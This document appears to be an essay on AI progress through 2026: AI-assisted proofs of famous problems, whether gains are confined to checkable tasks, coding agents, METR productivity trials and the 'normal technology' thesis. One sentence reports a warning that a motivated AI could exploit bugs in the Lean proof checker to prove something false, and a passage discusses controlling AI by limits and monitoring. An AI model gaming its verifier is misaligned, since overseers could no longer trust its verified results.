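Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number $x$ above 1 is prime with probability $1/\ln x$, independently of the others. The hypothesis is that the real count of primes up to $n$ differs from the count this predicts by no more than about $\sqrt{n}$, apart from slowly growing factors. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the prediction would be off by no more than about a million, apart from those factors.

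An equivalent version says that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. In August 2026, according to Anthropic, an unreleased version of Claude raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the hypothesis. By October, as Aaronson notes, AI had proved that none of these zeros is more than 3/8 away from the line. Mathematicians had long known only that the distance is always less than 1/2. Forecasters on Metaculus still did not expect a full proof until about 2035.

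On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his statement, including his description of what each of them did.

Mathematicians had already proved an analogous result with polynomials in place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses the fact that a polynomial can have the same root several times, which derivatives can detect. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative, so the method did not carry over. Alpöge set out to combine two ideas from a simplified problem and found a corresponding situation in number theory. This led the two of them to chain "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would imitate some of the missing repetition.

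For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or a thousand when $X$ is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that there were tens of such moments. He had chosen the direction, but said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

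Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, but he objected to the idea that AI had done it alone. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have. He described the work as a collaboration driven by a brilliant mathematician. This description fits Alpöge's account of how the work began better than his account of how it ended. However, Alpöge is the main witness to Claude's share of the work, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

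Others have confirmed the proof independently of Alpöge. He released it as 17.4 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, mathlib, confirmed it the next day. Rubinstein also compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written checker (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). None of these checks found an error.

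Marcus also called the proof inelegant because it was 250,000 pages long. He had taken that figure from Alpöge's announcement, and the next day Alpöge said the figure was a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that within a week of the announcement, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean version by 99.6%, to 76,000 lines.

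Even the short version is not an explanation. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of AI, but the guide still depends on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people understanding they can share. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't bear on what AI can do, because finding a correct argument is a capability even if the argument is unreadable.

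### Does AI need an expert guide?

Marcus may well be right that no AI of November 2026 could have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone. In September OpenAI set a large group of AI agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, including Riemann, and reported a solution to only one. But it soon moved agents off the others, so this was not a full attempt. The claim that AI needs an expert guide looks much weaker when applied to difficult mathematics in general.

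The problem that OpenAI's agents did solve concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach a "singularity", where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force applied to it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they got there:

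1. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others that it can break down.
2. About 100 agents first solved an easier problem, in which the fluid has no viscosity, in roughly 50 hours.
3. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it and gave them the easier solution.
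4. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the best ideas from each group and pass them on.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to put it into Lean and check it.

The staff chose the targets and moved ideas around, but their follow-up prompts drew on results the agents had found. This is closer to managing a research institute than to guiding a student through a proof. OpenAI had some outside help. It began after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and it could not rule out that anonymised data from other mathematicians' use of its products had improved its models. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same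 problem in November.

OpenAI's release on 6 October involved much less steering. The model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The release contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

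The next day Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, wrote that the system could be a legitimate step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data. He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the failure rate or the procedure. The number of problems attempted allows a rough estimate of the failure rate. If the model made progress on 372 of 4,000 problems, it made no publishable progress on about 91% of them. That is a high failure rate, but no expert guided it through the 372 successes one by one.

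The clearest counterexample is an algorithm for 3-SAT, a problem in logic. The solver gets a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables, each involving three of them, and must determine whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. Trying every assignment takes up to $2^n$ attempts. Computer scientists widely assumed that the exponent in any method's running time had to grow in proportion to $n$, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation. The new running time is $2^{o(n)}$, meaning its exponent grows more slowly than $n$.

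Anthropic (2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. AI had therefore overturned a central assumption of computer science without expert guidance, and people could understand the result quickly.

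These cases all come from mathematics and theoretical computer science, so they don't refute Marcus's main argument, but they do make it much more important. Progress would be slow even in mathematics if it were limited by a shortage of people like Alpöge, but if checking is the limit, progress could be extremely fast wherever someone finds a way to check.

### Why a checker matters so much

Suppose a model solves a certain hard problem on only one attempt in a thousand. If a company runs it 5,000 times, the chance of at least one correct answer is $1 - 0.999^{5000}$, or about 99.3%. The company then has to find the correct answer among thousands of wrong ones. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt is right and $f$ the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts by mistake. If the checker accepts every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are right is

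$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With $p = 0.001$, this gives:

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.2% |

If only one in a thousand candidate answers is right, a checker that errs once in a hundred times will accept about ten wrong answers for every right one. Such errors also harm training, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them.

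Lean comes close to the first row. Aaronson noted on 20 November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. He also warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit bugs in Lean to prove something false, though he saw no sign of that happening. Marcus is right that mathematics has an unusual advantage here. Medicine has nothing like mathlib, a library of over two million lines built by at least hundreds of people.

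However, Marcus overstates how much the results depend on this machinery. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (May 2026), he called the unit distance result "clearly impressive" and relayed the computer scientist Cal Newport's view that the real technical news was that the model had succeeded by written reasoning alone, without the elaborate tools that earlier systems used. Mathematicians read its long transcript and extracted the proof. In October, only about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean may have helped to train these models, but they did not always need it to produce a proof.

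Newport also compared OpenAI to a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight. If the model were brilliant in a more general way, he argued, OpenAI would show it solving problems worth money to its customers. The point has some force, but a famous theorem also makes a good demonstration because outsiders can verify it. A company would find it much harder to convince anyone that its model gave better business advice.

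In November Marcus compared the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's chess victory over Kasparov, as Mitchell had done for AI's success in mathematics. He called both an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else. The objection to Mitchell's comparison also applies to Marcus's, because the same model, Astra, put the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and learned the games of ARC-AGI-3. The comparison would be fairer if it concerned only the highest level of performance, since a model can write, program and play games but be exceptional only at checkable problems.

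Marcus treats checkable problems as a small and rather unprofitable area, but some people who accept his explanation draw the opposite conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote after the Riemann proof that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including, in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, making AI better at making AI. He thinks this is the one checkable activity that could expand what AI can do in every other area. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, disputes the gloomier reactions but agrees that leaps in mathematics will soon carry over to AI research.

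### Forecasts and research proposals

Forecasting falls between checkable and uncheckable problems. When a person or a program predicts an election result or an economic figure, nobody can prove yet that the prediction is good. A computer can score the prediction weeks or months later, once the outcome is known.

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a separate comparison on questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was about 20 points in spring 2025.

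These results count against a narrow version of Marcus's argument, in which AI excels only where a system like Lean can confirm an answer immediately. Forecasters, like business analysts, have to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence. A broader version still fits the results, because developers can train and test their systems on old forecasting questions with known answers. But if "verifiable" includes everything that somebody can eventually score, it includes many medical diagnoses and investment decisions, and the argument would no longer give much reason to expect slow progress in medicine or business.

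Judging research ideas is further from anything a machine can check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. According to ARC Prize's December results, Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved.

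This is the best evidence for Marcus's view, though the test is small. Random guessing on the 92 pairs would reach the 60% score about 4% of the time, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. The August result may therefore not have reflected much skill, and the November scores do not prove that newer models are worse. But they show no sign that a year of great progress in mathematics brought better judgement about research. The labels are also experts' opinions, not records of which project worked, so a model could disagree with the experts and be right, though nobody has shown that this happened.

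Together, the two tests favour a modified version of Marcus's claim. AI has advanced well beyond formal proof, into areas where real-world results eventually show whether an answer is right, but on this limited evidence it has advanced much less where expert judgement is the only available standard.

### What would settle the matter

The bet with Brundage probably won't settle whether progress is confined to checkable problems. Marcus could win because no AI had written a great screenplay, even if AI had become excellent at law, programming and biography. He could also lose without his main argument being refuted, if the judges accepted a mathematical discovery as the eighth completed task.

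A larger version of TASTE would be more informative. With 1,000 pairs of proposals, the standard error of a score near chance would be about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for 92 pairs, so luck could hardly explain a score of 60%. Researchers could carry out both proposals in some of the pairs and record which produced the more useful result. They would keep the pairs secret, and the model's developers would have to confirm that they had not trained it on similar judgements.

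If a model that was trained mainly on checkable problems then matched the human score, Marcus would be wrong that the gains do not carry over, at least for research. If models kept solving famous problems for another two or three generations but still scored near 50%, he would have strong evidence for his claim. If a company instead reached the human score by training a model on thousands of expert judgements, he would be right that skill in mathematics does not transfer by itself, but wrong to expect this to hold AI back for long.

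## Coding agents and the engineers' forecasts

A program is harder to check than a formal proof, which a computer can check completely, but easier to check than a research proposal, which only experts can judge. Tests can show that a program gives the right output, but not that another engineer can maintain it. Machine learning engineers write programs every day, so they could judge AI by giving it their own work. From 2025 many did so with coding agents, language models that read and edit files, run commands and correct errors over many steps.

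### What Karpathy changed his mind about

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about ten years off. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode was titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* after this remark. Karpathy had no formal model for the estimate. In the passage reproduced in *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he said he had watched about 15 years of predictions and thought the remaining problems were solvable but difficult. When he averaged it all out, he said, "it just feels like a decade to me".

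Karpathy was just as doubtful about agents. "They're cognitively lacking and it's just not working," he said, and he expected fixing this to take about a decade too, Coacci (2025) reported in Fortune. But his definition of an agent was demanding. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only a day before he heard the interview. Willison (2025) noticed that Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern a company would hire. People using different definitions could agree on everything the software did in October 2025 and still disagree about whether agents had arrived.

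In November, Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand, with autocomplete, and left 20% to agents. In December the proportions reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In a post that *LLM Coding Notes* dates to 26 January 2026, he called this the biggest change in roughly two decades of programming. He thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" around December, as quoted in *Karpathy on Claude Code*. He also wrote, in The Decoder's summary, that agents made subtle conceptual mistakes, acted on wrong assumptions without asking, and overcomplicated their solutions.

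In February he went further, saying that agents had barely worked before December and had since become reliable. His example in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* is a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes from a plain-English description. He thought it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. In a later interview, summarised in *Karpathy: Agents End Human-in-Loop Coding and Research*, he said he had probably not typed a line of code since December. He still holds engineers responsible for the result. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying that professionals who use agents must preserve the quality software had before.

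In these later statements, Karpathy changed his list of what models cannot do but gave no new date for AGI, though he may have shortened his timeline without saying so. He could revise one of his two October forecasts without revising the other. An agent that acts on a wrong assumption without asking can still write most of an expert's code, because the expert catches the mistake. It would be much less useful as an employee working alone, which was Karpathy's standard. Even so, he had expected agents to need years of work and changed his mind about coding in about two months, which is a good reason to put less trust in a ten-year forecast based on the same kind of intuition.

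### Three other engineers

Boris Cherny created Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Around the time of Karpathy's January post, he said that it wrote "pretty much 100%" of his team's code and had written all of his own for over two months. As its creator, he has a stake in its success. Addy Osmani, in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, quotes both Karpathy and Cherny but suspects that such figures apply more to new or personal projects than to established software.

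Tim Dettmers, an engineer known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware, embraced agents while rejecting the possibility of AGI. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, he argued that chips are running out of easy improvements while each further gain in AI takes exponentially more resources. In January 2026 he published *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, a guide to automating one's own work. His objection to AGI is about physical limits on computing, so finding agents useful gave him no reason to withdraw it. The two posts appeared only five weeks apart, and they don't show how he viewed developments later in 2026.

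Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for coding agents, moved his forecast slightly earlier. In April 2025 he expected AI to be able to do all remote work by around 2045. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. If "all remote work" and "full automation" mean the same thing, his forecast moved about five years earlier in 19 months. Even with a 2040 median, he gives about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

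### Sixteen developers and a stopwatch

A randomised trial by METR gives a strong reason to distrust engineers' personal experience as evidence here, even though they know the work and see the result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

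1. Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. The equivalent of a coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that job. There were 246 jobs, which took two hours on average.
3. With AI allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
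4. They recorded their screens and reported the time they had spent, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

The researchers then estimated the change in time,

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

after adjusting for how hard each job looked beforehand. The table applies their results to a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

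| Source of the figure | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The developers were 19% slower with AI but believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been close to zero. The evidence that the developers were mistaken is much stronger, since even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving.

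Becker and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions about AI from the result. These developers knew their code unusually well and had strict standards to meet, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. People can also underestimate how much AI helps. In an earlier experiment, programmers who built a simple web server finished 56% faster with AI but guessed they had saved only about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

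Karpathy's accounts have the same weakness, since nobody timed him building the dashboard by hand. The share of code that an agent writes is also a poor guide to the time it saves. If typing code takes a third of an engineer's week and an agent does all of it instantly, the agent writes 100% of the code but the engineer becomes 1.5 times as productive. Karpathy's October opinion that agents did not work was a personal impression too, so the trial gives a skeptic no reason to trust it over his January one.

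### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) published the results in February, and they suggested a speed-up. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with no effect. Some people announced an 18% productivity boost, a misreading that Bowley (2026) corrected in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

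METR itself called the data an unreliable signal, because developers had become unwilling to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back jobs they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take AI two hours and him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one job had taken.

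When developers hold back jobs that AI would speed up, the trial underestimates the time saved. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour jobs, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If she withholds three of the jobs that AI would speed up, the trial includes only seven jobs, which take six hours with AI, a saving of 14%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it can't tell by how much.

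METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The same people put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The difference makes sense if AI leads people to do extra jobs that are quick but unimportant. The median respondent remembered a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, claimed the smallest gains of any group.

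METR's newest method gives every participant AI, which avoids the problem of a control group unwilling to work without it. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that the newer model helps more on a task with a measurable goal, but it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

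### How well agents code in late 2026

Standard tests don't rely on impressions, but they have had their own problems. SWE-bench Verified, for two years the best-known coding test, has 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. A model receives the report and the code, and passes if its change satisfies hidden tests. Progress had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the test.

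OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that o3 often failed. In 59.4% of them, the tests or instructions were so faulty that even a perfect programmer might fail. One test, for example, required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. These roughly 82 faulty problems made up 16% of the whole set, so a capable model that had never seen the answers would probably stall at around 84%. Some models had seen the answers, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or specific details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case by using a memorized detail from a later version of the software.

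Skeptics had warned about memorised answers since GPT-4, and they were right about this test, which the whole industry used. The faulty problems, however, made models look worse than they were. A score near 80% could therefore come from a model that had memorised a lot or from one that could solve nearly every fair problem.

With *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the coding company Cognition tries to measure something closer to an engineer's job: whether a maintainer would accept the change. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the problems and marking criteria, each spending over 40 hours per task. The instructions are informal, and a good solution has to follow the project's conventions and fix other occurrences of the same bug, even if the instructions don't mention them. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero.

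At the launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are weighted averages of marks, not the percentage of changes that maintainers would accept. The harder test also spread the models out. Opus 5.5 and the open model Kimi K3 are 28 points apart, up from about 10 on the previous version. Cognition says models still struggle to infer what a user wants and to respect unstated constraints. Karpathy made a similar complaint in January. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

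### One report, two readings

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how agents perform on work that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated share of tasks that agents completed with no human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
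| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Success doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, which supports an optimistic view. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's assessors also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that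 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

A skeptic can reply that agents still need help with more than half of these tasks, and that the slowest part of a project limits its overall speed. Suppose agents succeed 79% of the time on half of a project's work, measured in hours, and 25% of the time on the other half, and that people redo every failure from scratch. People then do 48% of the original work, so they finish the project about twice as fast. Making agents perfect at the easier half would raise the speed-up only to 2.7 times, while raising their success rate on the harder half from 25% to 79% would raise it to 4.8 times.

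Evidence from outside the laboratories also supports the skeptics. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) studied 718 firms and found that agents increased coding productivity but that code review became a bottleneck. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a clear acceleration in mathematics but not in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient. One of the seven is a race to train a small language model quickly, based on code that Karpathy wrote. AI had contributed to some of the records, but the trend had not visibly steepened.

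The two sides mostly accept the same numbers and disagree about whether the weak areas will catch up. OpenAI's figure of 25% is an average over eleven weeks, so it can't show a trend. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure ability alone. The true improvement is larger than the rise suggests if researchers have started to hand over harder work, and smaller if they have learned to pick jobs that agents do well. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every few months, with separate scores for each kind of work, would settle much of the disagreement.

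Karpathy's own test was whether a company would hire an agent as it would an employee or intern. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. That is less independence than Karpathy had in mind, but it came 11 months after he said that agents needed a decade. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If output rises in proportion to staff, a researcher with agents does the work of about 1.7 without them, well within the range that METR's survey found. The question was hypothetical, though, and METR's first trial showed how far such estimates can be from the truth.

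## Narayanan, Kapoor and Brooks: from capability limits to slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect most workplaces outside OpenAI to take decades to change, even if OpenAI's agents could soon do everything its researchers ask of them. Unlike Marcus and Sutton, who point to abilities that current models lack, Narayanan and Kapoor now argue mainly from the gap between what a model can do and what people do with it. They say they are not AI skeptics, though Narayanan still thinks humanlike AI is a long way off. Brooks, who has spent decades building and selling robots, has moved in a similar direction.

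### Four stages, each with its own speed

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, a 15,000-word essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the view that AI is like a new species, and that the history of earlier technologies is therefore a poor guide to it. The essay describes what they see as the median outcome and gives no probabilities.

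*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from laboratory to economy into stages. The examples below come from slides Narayanan presented at the World Bank.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Making a capable model dependable in a particular job |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People have to learn new skills and change their habits |
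| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, professions and laws have to change, often together |

If a model can spot early signs of sepsis in patient records, a company still has to build it into a warning system that works with each hospital's software. Nurses have to learn when to trust the alarm, and the hospital has to decide who answers it at night and who is liable if it is wrong. A better model shortens few of these steps. Prospect magazine reports that Narayanan and Kapoor studied hospital tools of this kind and found that they often failed in real use.

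Some of the delay arises because AI products can learn certain things only through use. In the 2025 *Asterisk* debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan said that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations. His opponent, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, asked whether better models might transfer what they learn from areas with plentiful data. If they could, much of the delay at the product stage would disappear.

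### The argument for low risk

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety starts from the difference between ability and power, meaning the capacity to change the world. Even a brilliant model can move money or run a factory only if somebody connects it to a bank account or a factory. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan broadcast on 9 October, takes its title from this idea.

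They conclude that people can keep AI safe without first solving alignment, the problem of giving a model the right goals. People can limit what a system is allowed to do, monitor it and build in ways to stop it. They think such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Of the risks they discuss, they consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative.

They also argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. A persuasive email might be advertising or fraud, depending on who sends it and why. Defences are therefore needed in places such as email filters and banks, as well as in the model.

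They acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that slow adoption does nothing to prevent misuse. An attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or wait for a regulator. They rely instead on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover. Their example is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years and are free to anyone, but defenders used them too, and computer systems became safer. Restricting the best models would help for only a few months, they argue, because openly available ones soon catch up.

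The economic argument and the safety argument are therefore largely separate. Evidence that offices are slow to adopt AI tools does little to show whether AI is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can consistently accept one argument without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom the May essay replies, did so.

### How far the emphasis moved

In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about the limits of a model, showing that GPT-4 solved old programming problems but not new ones. Their newsletter was called AI Snake Oil, and in their 2024 book of the same name they set out to explain what AI can and can't do. In September 2025 they renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. In a guide published with the change, they wrote that they expected slow effects "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because society would respond gradually even to rapid progress. They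 added that a breakthrough announced the next day should not make readers more skeptical of their view.

Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis had clearly moved from AI's capabilities to its adoption, but reasoning models were probably not the cause. In March 2024 they had already argued that safety is not a property of a model, and that August they wrote about AI companies turning from models to products. Both pieces appeared before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September.

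Narayanan and Kapoor did keep some claims about the limits of AI's ability. In their 2025 essay, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, says that these predictions have already failed or soon will. That is premature for forecasting, since the best bots only tied with a team of professionals in summer 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory implies roughly this result, since they think expert teams are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. But the professionals had held a large lead only a year earlier. If the bots pull well ahead in 2027, the forecasting prediction will have failed.

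This test is useful because the wider thesis has few others. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. It predicts slow change however good the models become, so the capability gains that surprised Chollet and Kambhampati don't contradict it, but it is also less clear what would prove it wrong.

### Their response to coding agents

In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues replied in *AI as Normal Technology* later that week. They noted that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code, although toy operating systems are a common student project, and it released neither the prompt nor the code. They still accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence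 that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

Narayanan gave a fuller answer in July, in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging it, and delivering software the engineer can take responsibility for. Agents speed up the second part, which he puts at perhaps a third of the work. The other two parts may grow, because faster coding gives engineers more to specify and check.

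He also reported his team's measurements of reliability. An agent that gets 70% of its tasks right might succeed every time at the same 70 tasks in a hundred, and a company could safely give it those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, in which case it would get a given task right ten times in a row less than 3% of the time. Most companies could automate work with the first agent but not the second, yet the benchmarks his team examined gave both the same score. Over about 24 months of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

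Narayanan concludes that the obstacles to economic change lie outside the laboratory. He agrees, in one sense, that AGI is already here, because he thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without getting any better. Reliability complicates this argument because it is partly a property of the model, and a laboratory might improve it with the next release. If it did, companies could automate much more work without waiting for new laws or habits.

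In programming, for example, Karpathy handed most of his coding to agents within about a month, once he thought they had become good enough, and no institution had been reformed in the meantime. Narayanan can fairly reply that programmers adopt new tools faster than almost anyone, and that code review became a bottleneck at many firms once agents wrote more of the code. Still, the episode counts against his statement that the economic potential of AI is "not gated by capability", because programmers, at least, had been waiting for better models.

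### Mathematics and creativity

In the same keynote Narayanan said, as Marcus does, that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers. He named creativity as the clearest example of a task without them. He allowed that there might be a few exceptions in narrow areas, such as the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but he thought language models were nowhere close to the famous insights that connect two unrelated fields.

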